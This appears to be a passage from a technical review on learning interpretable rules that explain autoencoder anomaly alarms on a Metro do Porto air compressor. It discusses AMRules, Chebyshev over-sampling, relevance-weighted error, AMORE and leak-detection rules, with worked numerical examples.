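| Window | Mean oil temperature (°C) | Flowmeter maximum (m³/h) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 65 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 71 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 68 | 22 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 61 | 14 | 0.1 |
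| 7 | 69 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 66 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 70 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 67 | 15 | 0.3 |

The errors average 0.86 and their squares average 2.54, so the variance is 2.54 − 0.86² ≈ 1.80.

The best threshold for the flowmeter is 15. The eight windows at or below it have a mean error of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The two above it have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.25. The variance reduction is

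$$1.80-0.8\times 0.01-0.2\times 0.25\approx 1.74$$

The best threshold for the oil temperature is 67. The six cooler windows have a variance of about 0.009. The four warmer ones mix two high errors with two low ones, and their variance is 2.685. The variance reduction is

$$1.80-0.6\times 0.009-0.4\times 2.685\approx 0.72$$

The ratio is 0.72 / 1.74 ≈ 0.41. With ten examples and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.39. Their sum, 0.80, is below 1, so the default rule expands with a condition on the flowmeter.

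That condition could be "at most 15" or "above 15". Duarte and Gama do not specify which one the rule receives. If it is the side where the errors vary less, which allows the more accurate prediction, the first rule is:

*If the flowmeter maximum is at most 15, then the reconstruction error is 0.2.*

The rule is correct but useless to a mechanic, who would want the other half of the split, where the predicted error is 3.5. Windows like 5 and 9 now satisfy no rule. If an eleventh window arrives with a flow of 25, only the new default rule covers it.

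### What a rule predicts

The rule above predicts the average error of the windows it covers. Duarte and Gama also describe rules that predict with a linear model, which is a weighted sum of all the input quantities. AMRules adjusts the weights after each example. A rule can also switch between the average and the linear model, using whichever has had the lower absolute error recently. AMRules gives recent errors more weight by multiplying the accumulated errors by a factor slightly below 1 whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, an error from 100 examples ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

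Gama and colleagues have each rule predict the average error. This makes the rules easier to use as explanations, because a linear model on their 51 cycle features would add up to 52 coefficients to each rule. It also avoids a mismatch that Shaker and Hüllermeier describe between linear models and scoring splits by variance reduction. If the errors rise linearly with oil temperature, a linear model can predict them perfectly, but variance reduction still favours a split because the errors vary widely.

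AMRules can keep its rules as an ordered set, with the oldest rule first, or as an unordered set. The choice also affects learning, because only the rules that make the prediction learn from the example. MOA's *Regression*, a textbook chapter, reports that unordered sets seem slightly more accurate, while predictions from ordered sets are easier to understand because each comes from one rule. However, a later rule in an ordered set can't be understood alone, because the fifth rule, for example, applies only when its own conditions hold and none of the first four rules applies. Ribeiro and colleagues use an ordered set.

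Unordered sets have a drawback of their own when the aim is to explain alarms. Duarte and Gama weight each rule's prediction by the inverse of its recent error. Suppose one rule predicts 0.4 and has been wrong by 0.1 on average, while another predicts 3.0 and has been wrong by 0.4. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined prediction is

$$0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 3.0=0.92$$

The rule that predicts the high reconstruction error has little influence. Rules about ordinary operation will usually have smaller prediction errors, because ordinary reconstruction errors are close to one another. Gama and colleagues describe an unordered set as taking the plain mean of the rules' predictions instead. That would give 1.7, still well below their alarm threshold of 2.57.

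### Removing rules that have gone wrong

AMRules monitors the prediction errors of each rule and deletes the rule when they grow. Duarte and Gama use the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far the errors exceed their own average:

$$m_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(e_i-\bar{e}_i-\gamma\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the rule's error on its $i$-th example, $\bar{e}_i$ is the average error up to that point, and $\gamma$ is a small tolerance. $m_n$ drifts slowly downwards while the errors are stable and rises when they grow. AMRules deletes the rule once $m_n$ is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far.

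If a rule has been wrong by 0.1 on each of 200 windows and is then wrong by 1.1 on every window, each new window adds a little less than 1 to the sum. With $\gamma=0.005$ and $\lambda=5$, the sum is 4.9 above its minimum after five of these windows and 5.9 above it after six, so AMRules deletes the rule at the sixth. A smaller $\lambda$ would delete a failing rule sooner but would also delete good rules after a few large errors that occur by chance.

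Gama and colleagues chose another detector, the drift detection method (DDM). It tracks the share of wrong predictions, $p$, and the standard deviation of that share, $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It remembers the values at which $p+s$ was lowest and signals a change when

$$p+s>p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

If a model is at its best after 100 predictions, with 10% of them wrong, then $s_{\min}$ is 0.03 and DDM signals a change when $p+s$ passes 0.19. DDM suits classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. A rule that predicts a reconstruction error of 1.6 when the actual error is 1.9 is off by 0.3, and Gama and colleagues do not explain how they feed such differences to DDM.

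Either detector can cause AMRules to delete a rule just when an alarm needs explaining. Suppose a rule predicts an error of 0.2 whenever the oil temperature is below 68, and a leak starts while the oil is still cool. The autoencoder's error rises to 3, the rule's prediction is off by 2.8, and AMRules deletes the rule after a few windows. The deletion is useful because the rule no longer holds, but the new default rule, or another rule that covers the same windows, has to collect examples before it can offer a replacement condition. Until then, a mechanic who asks about the alarm may not learn which sensor it is linked to.

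### Why the plain algorithm describes ordinary operation

On the Metro do Porto data, plain AMRules learned four rules, and none of them predicted an error above the alarm threshold. Gama and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error objective, which rewards predictions close to the average. The variance reduction can be rewritten to show the effect of rarity. If a share $p$ of the examples lies on one side of the split, and the mean errors on the two sides are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then

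$$VR=p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$$

Imagine 1,000 windows. In 495 of them the compressor mostly idles and the reconstruction error is 0.1. In another 495 it works under load and the error is 0.9. The remaining ten come from a leak, half of them mostly idling and half under load, and have an error of 3.5. A split on the flowmeter that isolates the leak scores

$$0.01\times 0.99\times(3.5-0.5)^2\approx 0.089$$

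A split on the motor current that separates idling from load has mean errors of 0.134 and 0.926 on its two sides, so it scores

$$0.5\times 0.5\times(0.926-0.134)^2\approx 0.157$$

AMRules splits on the motor current, although neither of the current's two ordinary states would raise an alarm. The leak would have to account for nearly 2% of the windows before AMRules chose the flowmeter instead. A later expansion may still split on the flowmeter, but only after the rule has collected more examples.

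If the rule then keeps the side with less variation, as in the ten-window example, the bias gets worse. That side will usually be the ordinary one, because ordinary errors lie close together near zero, whereas abnormal ones can lie anywhere above the threshold. The abnormal windows stay with the default rule. If they make up 1% of the stream, the new default rule needs 10,000 windows, or about 35 days at five-minute intervals, to collect the 100 examples for its first attempt to expand. Until then, it may predict the error for a leak quite well, since it covers little else. But it has no conditions, so the system can predict the high error without explaining it.

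Averaging can also hide alarms. If a rule covers ninety ordinary windows with an error of 0.2 and ten abnormal ones with an error of 3.5, it predicts the mean, 0.53. The rule then looks like it describes normal operation, even though it covers all ten alarms.

AMRules also has a filter that could work against its use here. Before a rule learns from an example, the filter checks whether the example is anomalous compared with those the rule has covered before, and if so, the rule skips it. Duarte and Gama introduced the filter to protect the learner from outliers, but in this application the outliers are what the engineer wants to understand. For each quantity, the filter computes

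$$U=1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the rule's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With the usual limit of 0.9, a quantity counts as anomalous if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average. The scores are then combined as the sum of $\log U$ over the anomalous quantities, divided by the same sum over all quantities, and the rule skips the example if the result exceeds 0.99.

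This test is very strict. An ordinary feature always adds more to the denominator than an anomalous one. If even one of the 51 features is ordinary, the result cannot exceed 50/51, or about 0.98, so the rule skips a window only when all 51 are anomalous. However, River uses a different score and threshold, and Gama and colleagues left most of its settings at their defaults. Anyone who repeats the experiment should count how many high-error windows the learner skips.

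Gama and colleagues' own remedy for the bias towards ordinary operation is over-sampling, which shows windows with unusual errors to the learner several times.

### The autoencoder as a moving target

Most rule learners for data streams have to adapt as the machine changes. In the two-layer design, the rule learner also has to adapt to changes in the autoencoder that models the machine, because Gama and colleagues keep retraining it and updating its threshold. After each retraining, the same window can get a different error even though the compressor has not changed.

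Suppose an autoencoder trained in winter gives an error of 1.5 to windows with an oil temperature above 68, and AMRules has learned a rule that predicts this. Retraining on summer data reduces the error for such windows to 0.3. The rule's output is an average over all the examples since its last expansion. If 300 of them came before the retraining and 100 after it, the rule predicts

$$\frac{300\times 1.5+100\times 0.3}{400}=1.2$$

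which describes neither the old autoencoder nor the new one. The change detector should eventually delete the rule, and with 100 hot windows to learn from, it has a fair chance.

AMRules is slowest to correct rules about failures, which are the rules an engineer most wants to consult after an alarm. It tests a rule only when an input satisfies the rule's conditions, and months may pass without a leak. A rule learned from the February pipe burst could still be in the set in May, even if the autoencoder has been retrained several times and would now give the same readings a different error. The Page-Hinkley test in the earlier example needed six bad predictions, which would take six weeks for a rule that covers one window a week.

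A change in the threshold can make a rule obsolete even if the rule's prediction stays the same. Gama and colleagues give a rule with an output of 2.67, just above their threshold of 2.57. If retraining raises the threshold to 3.0, the same rule describes windows that no longer set off an alarm.

Retraining can also hide a fault. When a leak grows slowly, each week's windows may look normal enough to pass the detector and enter the training data, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct slightly worse compressor behaviour. The errors would then stay low, leaving the rule learner no high errors to explain. Gama and colleagues do not report how often they retrained the network or how many rules the change detector removed, so it is hard to tell how much any of this affected their results.

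A simple precaution is to store the autoencoder's version and the threshold with each rule, so that an engineer can see whether the rule predates the current model. A more thorough one is to keep recent sensor data. After each retraining, the engineer could then run the stored windows through the new autoencoder, recompute their errors and learn the rules from scratch. Sixteen sensors read once per second produce about 41 million numbers a month, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The stored data should also include windows from past failures, because the latest month will usually contain no failures.

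## Making rare high errors count in rule learning

In the last section's example, ten of 1,000 windows came from a leak and had an error of 3.5. The same example shows that a learner is penalized little for missing every alarm. A model that predicts the two ordinary errors, 0.1 and 0.9, exactly but misses the leak completely has a root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared miss) of 0.30. A model that predicts the leak exactly but gives 0.5 for every ordinary window has an RMSE of 0.40. The first model is better by RMSE, the usual measure, although it is useless for explaining alarms.

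Statisticians call this problem imbalanced regression. According to Avelino (2025), the most common remedy is to change the mix of training examples. Gama and colleagues do this by over-sampling the compressor data.

### How often to show a window

Their method, Chebyshev over-sampling or ChebyOS, needs a measure of how rare an error is. It takes one from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

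$$\Pr(|y-\bar{y}|\ge t\sigma)\le\frac{1}{t^2}$$

The inequality follows from the definition of the variance $\sigma^2$ as the average squared distance from the mean. If a share $q$ of the values lies at least $t\sigma$ from the mean, those values contribute at least $q\,t^2\sigma^2$ to that average. They can't contribute more than the whole average, so $q\,t^2\sigma^2\le\sigma^2$ and $q\le 1/t^2$. At most a quarter of the values can therefore lie two or more standard deviations from the mean, and at most 4% can lie five or more away. For $t\le 1$ the inequality is trivial, because no share exceeds 1.

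For each new window, ChebyOS computes the distance of its error from the mean in standard deviations and rounds it up:

$$t=\frac{|y-\bar{y}|}{\sigma},\qquad K=\lceil t\rceil$$

AMRules then trains on the window $K$ times. During the air leak of 28 February 2022, one window had a reconstruction error of 3.83. Gama and colleagues do not report the mean and standard deviation. With illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.5, which the table also uses, $t$ is (3.83 − 0.6) / 0.5 ≈ 6.5, and AMRules trains on the window seven times.

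| Reconstruction error | $t$ | Times shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2.57 (alarm threshold) | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3.83 | 6.5 | 7 |

In the example of 1,000 windows, the mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.50. With these values, AMRules trains on each leak window six times and on each ordinary window once. The leak now supplies 60 of 1,050 examples, or 5.7% instead of 1%, and the flowmeter split scores

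$$0.057\times 0.943\times(3.5-0.5)^2\approx 0.48$$

compared with 0.089 before. The score of the motor current split falls slightly, from 0.157 to 0.142. AMRules therefore splits on the flowmeter, and its rules can describe the leak.

The effect weakens the longer a failure lasts. If a stream has only two error values and a share $p$ of its windows has the higher one, those windows lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. This distance is about 10 when $p$ is 1%, 3 when it is 10%, and 1 when it is 50%. The weakening is mostly sensible, since a condition that fills half the stream doesn't need extra copies.

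### Weighting mistakes by relevance

Plain RMSE is a poor test of such a method, as explained at the start of this section, so Gama and colleagues also use a relevance function $\phi$, which gives each reconstruction error a weight between 0 and 1. They derive it from a boxplot of the last 1,000 errors. Relevance is 0 up to the median, rises smoothly to 1 at the upper adjacent value (the largest error no more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile), and stays at 1 beyond it.

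Suppose the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the median is 0.3, and the upper adjacent value is 0.7. With a curve that is flat at both ends, an error of 0.5 has a relevance of 0.5, and relevance passes 0.8 at an error of about 0.59. The same quartiles give an alarm threshold of 1.0, so some windows count as highly relevant even though they would not set off an alarm.

The weighted measure is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_\phi=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(y_i)\,(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

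where $y_i$ is the autoencoder's error on window $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the rules' prediction of it. Take 99 ordinary windows with an error of 0.3 and one abnormal window with an error of 3.8. Predicting 0.3 throughout gives 0.35 on both measures. Predicting 0.7 throughout raises the RMSE to 0.50 but lowers the weighted version to 0.31.

In this example, a model that predicts 3.8 for every window would have a weighted error of zero, because errors on windows with zero relevance don't count. Yet its predictions would mean that the machine is always in alarm. The weighted error therefore needs to be reported with a second measure, such as the plain RMSE or the number of ordinary windows for which the rules predict an alarm.

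### The comparison on the Metro do Porto compressor

Gama and colleagues ran AMRules on the compressor data with and without over-sampling, with the same settings in both cases.

| | Plain AMRules | AMRules with ChebyOS |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.9597 | 0.9641 |
| Relevance-weighted RMSE | 3.0869 | 3.0986 |
| Number of rules | 4 | 6 |
| Rules with an output above 2.57 | 0 | 2 |
| Relative running time | 1.00 | 1.05 |
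| Relative memory | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The rise in plain RMSE is expected, because training used a changed mix of examples. The weighted error should have fallen, but it rose too. Both changes are below half a percent, and Gama and colleagues report a single comparison without a measure of random variation, so the results show no clear effect of over-sampling on either error.

The gain lies in which rules exist. Only the over-sampled version learned rules with an output above the alarm threshold of 2.57. Two of the printed rules meet this description:

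- *If B3_MC is above 2.9, then the reconstruction error is 2.67.*
- *If Max_Oil is above 0.9 and Med_DV is above −3.2, then the reconstruction error is 2.64.*

B3_MC appears to be the motor current in the first part of the emptying phase, when the compressor should have stopped filling the tanks. Gama and colleagues link the rule that tests it to an air leak, and the second rule, which tests the maximum oil temperature, to the oil leak. They conclude that plain AMRules captured none of the failures. An engineer would find these two rules more useful than a slightly smaller average error, but two rules from one train are weak evidence for a method. The printed selection contains seven rules and the table lists six, so the two probably come from different points in the stream.

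The weighted error is three times as large as the plain one, although by the formula above it cannot be larger, because relevance never exceeds 1. Gama and colleagues mention a relevance threshold of 0.8, and they probably averaged only over windows above it. If so, the rules' predictions for those windows were off by about 3.1 on average, with or without over-sampling. The ratio of the squared figures, 0.92 / 9.53, implies that such windows make up at most a tenth of the data.

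Gama and colleagues measured the errors while the rules were still being learned, which may explain why the new rules did not reduce this miss. A rule that appears halfway through a leak cannot improve the predictions for earlier windows, and with three failures in six months, it has few later chances to help.

Over-sampling can help AMRules predict rare values, although the compressor data do not show this. Aminian, Gama and Ribeiro (2025), in *Histogram Approaches for Imbalanced Data Streams Regression*, tested AMRules on 13 benchmark datasets in which rare cases made up between 2% and 25% of the examples. A related form of over-sampling significantly reduced the weighted error on nine datasets and increased it on none, but plain RMSE got significantly worse on four and better on two. When that method was compared directly with ChebyOS, each had a significantly lower weighted error than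 the other on three datasets.

In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) applied AMRules with ChebyOS to a weaving loom. The rules predicted the combined score of four anomaly detectors instead of a reconstruction error. The rule learner took about 1,600 seconds for 260,000 events, or six milliseconds each, so it can run live even with the extra copies from over-sampling. Risca and colleagues did not test the rules without over-sampling.

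### What copying does to the learner

A copy contains no new information, but AMRules counts it as another example. The Hoeffding bound assumes independent observations, so copies make the margin $\epsilon$ too small, and AMRules can choose the wrong sensor on too little evidence. Showing fifteen leak windows seven times each gives 105 examples and reduces $\epsilon$ from 0.32 to 0.12 at $\delta=0.05$. AMRules then accepts the best split even if the second-best scores up to 88% as high, although the limit for fifteen windows should be 68%.

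Copying the examples does shorten the wait between split attempts, which is otherwise more than eight hours. If each leak window counts seven times, fifteen of them make up the 100 examples that AMRules needs, and the first attempt comes after 75 minutes. In a case like the MetroPT2 air leak, the earlier attempt could decide whether the workshop gets an explanation before the low-pressure signal comes on. A cleaner implementation would use $K$ as a weight in the variance reduction but count each window only once in the bound. It could still attempt splits early, but it would need stronger evidence to accept one.

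Copies also raise a rule's output. Suppose a rule covers 60 ordinary windows with an error of 0.2 and 40 abnormal ones with an error of 3.5. The average is 1.52. If AMRules trains on each abnormal window six times, the output becomes

$$\frac{60\times 0.2+240\times 3.5}{300}=2.84$$

The rule now predicts an alarm, although most of the windows it covers are ordinary. Both compressor rules quoted above predict barely more than 2.57, so the true average error of the windows they cover could well be below that value. Gama and colleagues interpret a rule's output as the severity of the failure, but an inflated average is a poor measure of severity. The learner could easily keep a second average that counts each window once, and show that one to the mechanic. The inflated average would still be useful for finding rules that cover many high errors.

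Repeating high-error windows can also make AMRules delete a rule because of a single glitch. AMRules uses the Page-Hinkley test to delete a rule once its accumulated excess error passes a limit, for example 5. Suppose a rule is usually wrong by 0.1 but is wrong by 3.2 during a one-off sensor glitch. The first copy of that window adds about 3.1 to the sum, and a second copy takes it past the limit. The detector's smoothing would prevent an alarm after a single bad window, but it would not prevent the deletion.

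Because $t$ measures distance in both directions, ChebyOS also copies windows with unusually low errors. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, AMRules trains twice on every window with an error below 0.1. If 200 of 1,000 windows are this easy to reconstruct, they add 200 copies, while ten leak windows shown seven times add only 60. The relevance function gives these low errors no weight, so the sampling emphasizes windows that the evaluation ignores. This problem disappears when the standard deviation exceeds the mean, because errors cannot be negative. Otherwise, setting $K$ to 1 for every error below the mean fixes it.

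### Dropping ordinary windows instead

Under-sampling changes the mix by dropping common examples. Aminian and colleagues describe a Chebyshev version, ChebyUS, which decides whether to use an example by comparing the score $1/t^2$ with a random number between 0 and 1. If it keeps examples whose score is below the random number, the window with an error of 3.83 has a score of 0.024 and is kept 98% of the time, while a window with an error of 1.5 is kept 69% of the time. Windows within one standard deviation of the mean would never be kept, so a working version has to let some of them through, or the rule learner would have nothing to compare the failures with.

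Under-sampling makes no copies, so each remaining example is a separate window. But it slows learning, because collecting 100 examples takes about 42 hours if one window in five is kept. Over-sampling also did better with AMRules on the 13 benchmarks. With the histogram methods of Aminian and colleagues, its weighted error was significantly lower than that of under-sampling on eight datasets and higher on none. Gama and colleagues also found over-sampling the most effective option for the compressor, though they give no figures for the alternative.

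The histogram methods address another limit of Chebyshev sampling, which recognises rare values only if they are far from the mean. They count how many past targets fall into each interval. For under-sampling, they keep an example from interval $j$ with probability

$$P=e^{-\beta\,c_j/c_{\max}}$$

where $c_j$ is the interval's count, $c_{\max}$ is the largest count, and $\beta$ controls the strength. In the stream with errors of 0.1 and 0.9, a rare error of 0.5 would lie close to the mean, so ChebyOS would show it only once, whereas a histogram would register it as rare. For explaining alarms this hardly matters, because the errors of interest are at the top of the range. The histogram version is also gentle. With $\beta=1$, the value in most of Aminian and colleagues' experiments, the rarest examples are at most 2.7 times as likely to stay as the commonest.

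Some methods create new rare examples instead of copying old ones. SmoteR, which Aminian and colleagues review, places a synthetic example between two rare ones. This is risky for a machine with several kinds of failure. If an air leak has a flow of 24 m³/h and an oil temperature of 62 °C, and an oil leak has 14 m³/h and 80 °C, the halfway point is 19 m³/h and 71 °C. Neither failure looks like that. The autoencoder might reconstruct such a window well, but the rule learner would be trained on it as a high-error example.

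### Searching only for rules about high errors

With resampling, AMRules still has to describe the whole range of errors. An engineer who only wants to understand alarms can instead look for rules in the high-error region alone. Subgroup discovery has long taken this approach. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017) contrasts it with ordinary rule learning because it looks for individual rules of interest and does not try to describe every class.

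Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*, developed a method of this kind called AMORE. The user chooses a region $Y$ of the model's output, and AMORE searches for conditions $X$ on the inputs that make this output as likely as possible:

$$\max_X\ \Pr(y\in Y\mid x\in X)$$

The rule may test only a limited number of quantities, and it must cover a minimum number of training examples, called its support. Chen and colleagues tested the method on classifiers but note that the region for a continuous output can be a range of values. For the compressor, that range would be all reconstruction errors above 2.57.

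AMORE builds the rule one condition at a time. It divides each quantity into small intervals. For each interval, it divides the share of all target examples that fall there by the share of all examples that fall there. Starting from an interval where this ratio peaks, it adds neighbouring intervals until the rule has enough support, then adds more only if they raise the ratio. It repeats this search for the next quantity, using only the examples that satisfy the conditions so far. Because an exact search would take too long, AMORE keeps only a few of the best candidates at each step, so it may miss the best rule overall.

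In the example of 1,000 windows, flow is high in all ten leak windows and in no others, so the ratio for high flow is 1 / 0.01 = 100. Motor current is high in half the leak windows and half of all windows, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't help identify the leak. AMORE would choose the flowmeter without any copying, because the calculation doesn't use the difference between idling and working under load.

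The user needs to choose the minimum support carefully when alarms are this rare. If it is set to 50 windows, AMORE has to widen the interval until the rule covers at least 40 ordinary windows along with the ten from the leak, so at most 20% of the windows it covers can be abnormal. If it is set to five, the rule may fit only a single unusual afternoon.

Chen and colleagues compared AMORE with decision trees on six prediction targets. The two methods differed most on a model that predicts diabetes, where each method could use only one quantity. Both chose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months.

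| | AMORE | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | HbA1c at least 6.643 | HbA1c above 6.349 |
| Patients covered | 2,736 | 14,501 |
| Share of them that the model predicts as diabetic | 99.3% | 51.5% |
| Fitness | 0.202 | 0.033 |

A rule's fitness is the number of target examples it covers minus the number of other examples it covers, all divided by the size of the target region. These figures imply that the model predicted diabetes for about 13,400 patients. AMORE's rule covers only a fifth of them, while the tree's rule covers more than half but is wrong about nearly half the patients it covers. The methods were closer on the other five targets, and the tree had a slightly higher fitness on handwritten digits. All these figures describe the training data, so they do not show how well the rules would work on new examples.

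A rule that is almost always right but covers only a fifth of the alarms leaves a workshop with no explanation for the rest. The engineer could remove the alarms it covers, run AMORE again, and repeat until few remain. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) instead makes coverage part of the search. Inputs inside the region it finds should lead to the chosen output with high probability, and inputs outside it should lead to other outputs. The method was tested on credit risk, mushrooms and phishing websites. Its region is the set of inputs where a learned function is at most zero, so it can be read as an if-then rule only if that function has a simple shape.

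Unlike AMRules, AMORE does not predict how large the error will be. It treats an error of 2.6 and one of 10 alike because both lie in the region. Also unlike AMRules, it works on a stored dataset, so an engineer would have to run it again whenever the autoencoder or its threshold changes. That is a small burden for a single compressor, and AMORE would avoid most of the side effects of copying.

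## Learning rules that separate alarms from normal operation

Jakobs and colleagues train their rules on a yes-or-no label for each window, failure or no failure, instead of on the reconstruction error, because a mechanic looking up an alarm usually doesn't need to know whether the error was 3 or 12. They argue that the previous rules for the Metro do Porto compressor, which were learned from single seconds of data, are too fine-grained to describe a whole failure, so they use the window summaries described earlier. They also argue that predicting the size of the error makes the rules more complicated than an explanation needs to be.

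The earlier example of 1,000 windows supports their point about the target. There, AMRules learned to predict the error and split on the motor current, although only the flowmeter distinguished the ten leak windows from the rest. If the target is instead a label, 0 for the 990 ordinary windows and 1 for the ten leak windows, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A split on the flowmeter removes all of this variance. A split on the motor current removes none, because it leaves five leak windows among the 500 on each side. The learner therefore splits on the flowmeter without any over-sampling.

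With this label, however, a window with an error just below the threshold counts as normal, the same as one that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, so the rules cannot show that a leak is getting worse.

### Collecting examples while a failure develops

The labels come from the detector's smoothed output. Jakobs and colleagues call this output the probability of failure, but it is a weighted share of the recent windows that were abnormal. Five abnormal windows in a row raise it from zero to above 0.5, which triggers the alarm.

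The rule learner keeps summarized windows in two collections, a history of normal operation and a buffer of examples from a failure that may be developing. Each new window goes into one or the other depending on a warning level, which is below 0.5. Jakobs and colleagues do not give its exact value, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.2.

| Abnormal windows in a row | Smoothed output | State | Where the newest window goes |
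|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | Normal | History |
| 2 | 0.28 | Warning | Buffer |
| 3 | 0.39 | Warning | Buffer |
| 4 | 0.48 | Warning | Buffer |
| 5 | 0.56 | Failure | Buffer |

In the failure state, the algorithm labels every window in the buffer "failure" and every window in the history "no failure". If its current rules don't fit all these labels, it trains new decision trees until they separate the two groups without error. A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests, and each path that ends in "failure" can be written as a rule. The algorithm trains several trees because there is often more than one way to separate a few failure windows from the rest.

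The algorithm treats the failure as over when the smoothed output stops rising. It then prints the rules, empties the buffer and resumes filling the history.

This way of storing windows can mislabel them. In the table, the first abnormal window enters the history as an example of normal operation, although it may look the same as the second, which enters the buffer. A tree that must separate the history from the buffer perfectly has to split these windows on some difference, even a meaningless one. A warning level below 0.15 would avoid this, but every isolated glitch would trigger a warning.

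An intermittent fault causes more trouble. If abnormal and normal windows alternate, the smoothed output eventually swings between 0.46 and 0.54, rising at every abnormal window and falling at every normal one. Each fall empties the buffer, so it never holds more than one window, and the trees have only one example of the failure to learn from. An easy improvement would be to empty the buffer only after several falls in a row.

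### The rules for two leaks

Jakobs and colleagues tested the method on MetroPT2. They trained the autoencoder on data from before 1 June 2022 and set the error threshold at three times the 99th percentile of the errors on the last 30% of the training windows. The detector found both leaks more than an hour and a half before the start times in the maintenance reports and raised no false alarms.

The rules were very short. Jakobs and colleagues also learned rules without the flowmeter's data, because the flowmeter is expensive and Metro do Porto cannot fit it to every train.

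| Windows to separate from normal operation | Rule with the flowmeter | Rule without the flowmeter |
|---|---|---|
| Air leak, 4 June | Flowmeter maximum above 16.05 | Oil temperature maximum above 72.16 |
| Oil leak, 11 July | Flowmeter maximum above 16.18 | TP2 maximum above 10.61, or motor current minimum at most 0.01 |
| Both leaks | Flowmeter maximum above 9.58 | A small tree that tests motor current, oil temperature and TP2 |

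The oil leak rule includes a condition on motor current only because the tree needs it to separate one window from 53,486 others. The condition probably has no physical meaning, since its threshold of 0.01 A is close to the roughly 0 A that the motor draws when it is off. Jakobs and colleagues suggest dropping it and keeping only the condition on TP2, the pressure at the compressor. Similarly, the TP2 test in the tree for both leaks matters for only two windows. Allowing the trees a few mistakes would produce the shorter rules directly.

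These counts do not fit the five-minute step that Jakobs and colleagues describe. The whole dataset has about 7.1 million rows, which yield fewer than 24,000 windows at that step. They may have used a shorter step when they learned the rules. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this, because a shorter step would also shorten the smoothing delay.

The rules separate failures from normal operation but do not identify which failure occurred. Both leaks push the air flow over the same threshold, so a mechanic can't tell them apart from the flowmeter rule. The rules without the flowmeter could mislead, since the air leak rule tests the oil temperature and the oil leak rule tests the air pressure. Oil temperature may be relevant to an air leak because a compressor that keeps running to make up for lost air probably heats its oil. But a mechanic would have to work that out, and might well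 check the oil first.

### What two leaks can establish

Together, the flowmeter rules imply that every failure window reached more than 16.05 m³/h and no normal window exceeded 9.58 m³/h. Any threshold between the two would label these data perfectly. Jakobs and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many rules fit equally well, and that nobody should read the thresholds as the point at which a part breaks. The choice could still matter for the next failure, because a small leak with a peak flow of 12 m³/h would satisfy the rule at 9.58 but not the one at 16.05.

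Jakobs and colleagues did not report how the June rule would have performed in July, but it can be worked out from the same figures. If the workshop had kept applying that rule, with its threshold of 16.05, it would have caught the July oil leak, because all the failure windows exceeded 16.18. No normal window would have triggered it. This is better evidence than a perfect fit to old data, because the rule existed before the second leak, but it comes from only one leak on one train. The published algorithm could not have used the June rule in July, since it discards its rules at the end of each failure.

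The evidence for the oil temperature rule is weaker. The algorithm starts with an empty history, so if Jakobs and colleagues started it with the test period on 1 June, it had processed little more than three days of normal operation when the air leak began. Any quantity that happened to be higher that morning than in the previous three days would have separated the leak from normal operation perfectly. The rule could therefore also hold on a hot August afternoon with no leak.

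A longer history would help, but Jakobs and colleagues point out that theirs grows without limit. As the history grows, perfect separation gets harder, because every odd window can require another condition in the rules. For a single compressor, this is a bigger problem than storage, since 60 numbers per window and 288 windows a day come to about six million numbers a year. Jakobs and colleagues suggest keeping a random sample of the history, dropping old windows more readily than new ones, or using clustering to choose representative windows. All of these would keep the history small, and they would often remove the odd windows too.

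The most serious limitation is that the rules without the flowmeter in the table above depend on labels from a detector that did have one. A good autoencoder was hard to train on MetroPT-3, which has no flowmeter, and early experiments produced many false alarms. MetroPT2 was also much harder to model without the flowmeter. A train without a flowmeter could use the finished rules, but its own detector might not produce labels good enough to learn new ones.

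### Whether the autoencoder is still needed

The detector's encoder and decoder each have ten blocks of neural network layers, but a single threshold gives the same answer on these data. Jakobs and colleagues conclude that MetroPT2 is not a very challenging dataset and that early detection does not seem to need deep learning when a flowmeter is available. They suspect that the detector mainly reacts to the flowmeter, because its output rises at the same time as the air flow. They recommend that future studies remove the flowmeter or use MetroPT-3.

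Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues for dropping the black box. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that matched it 90% of the time would be wrong in one case out of ten, and users couldn't tell which. Engineers would also have two models to troubleshoot. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule against deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. By that standard, the flowmeter threshold should replace the autoencoder on MetroPT2.

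Rudin also argues that simpler models are not generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought larger gains, because doing so exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them.

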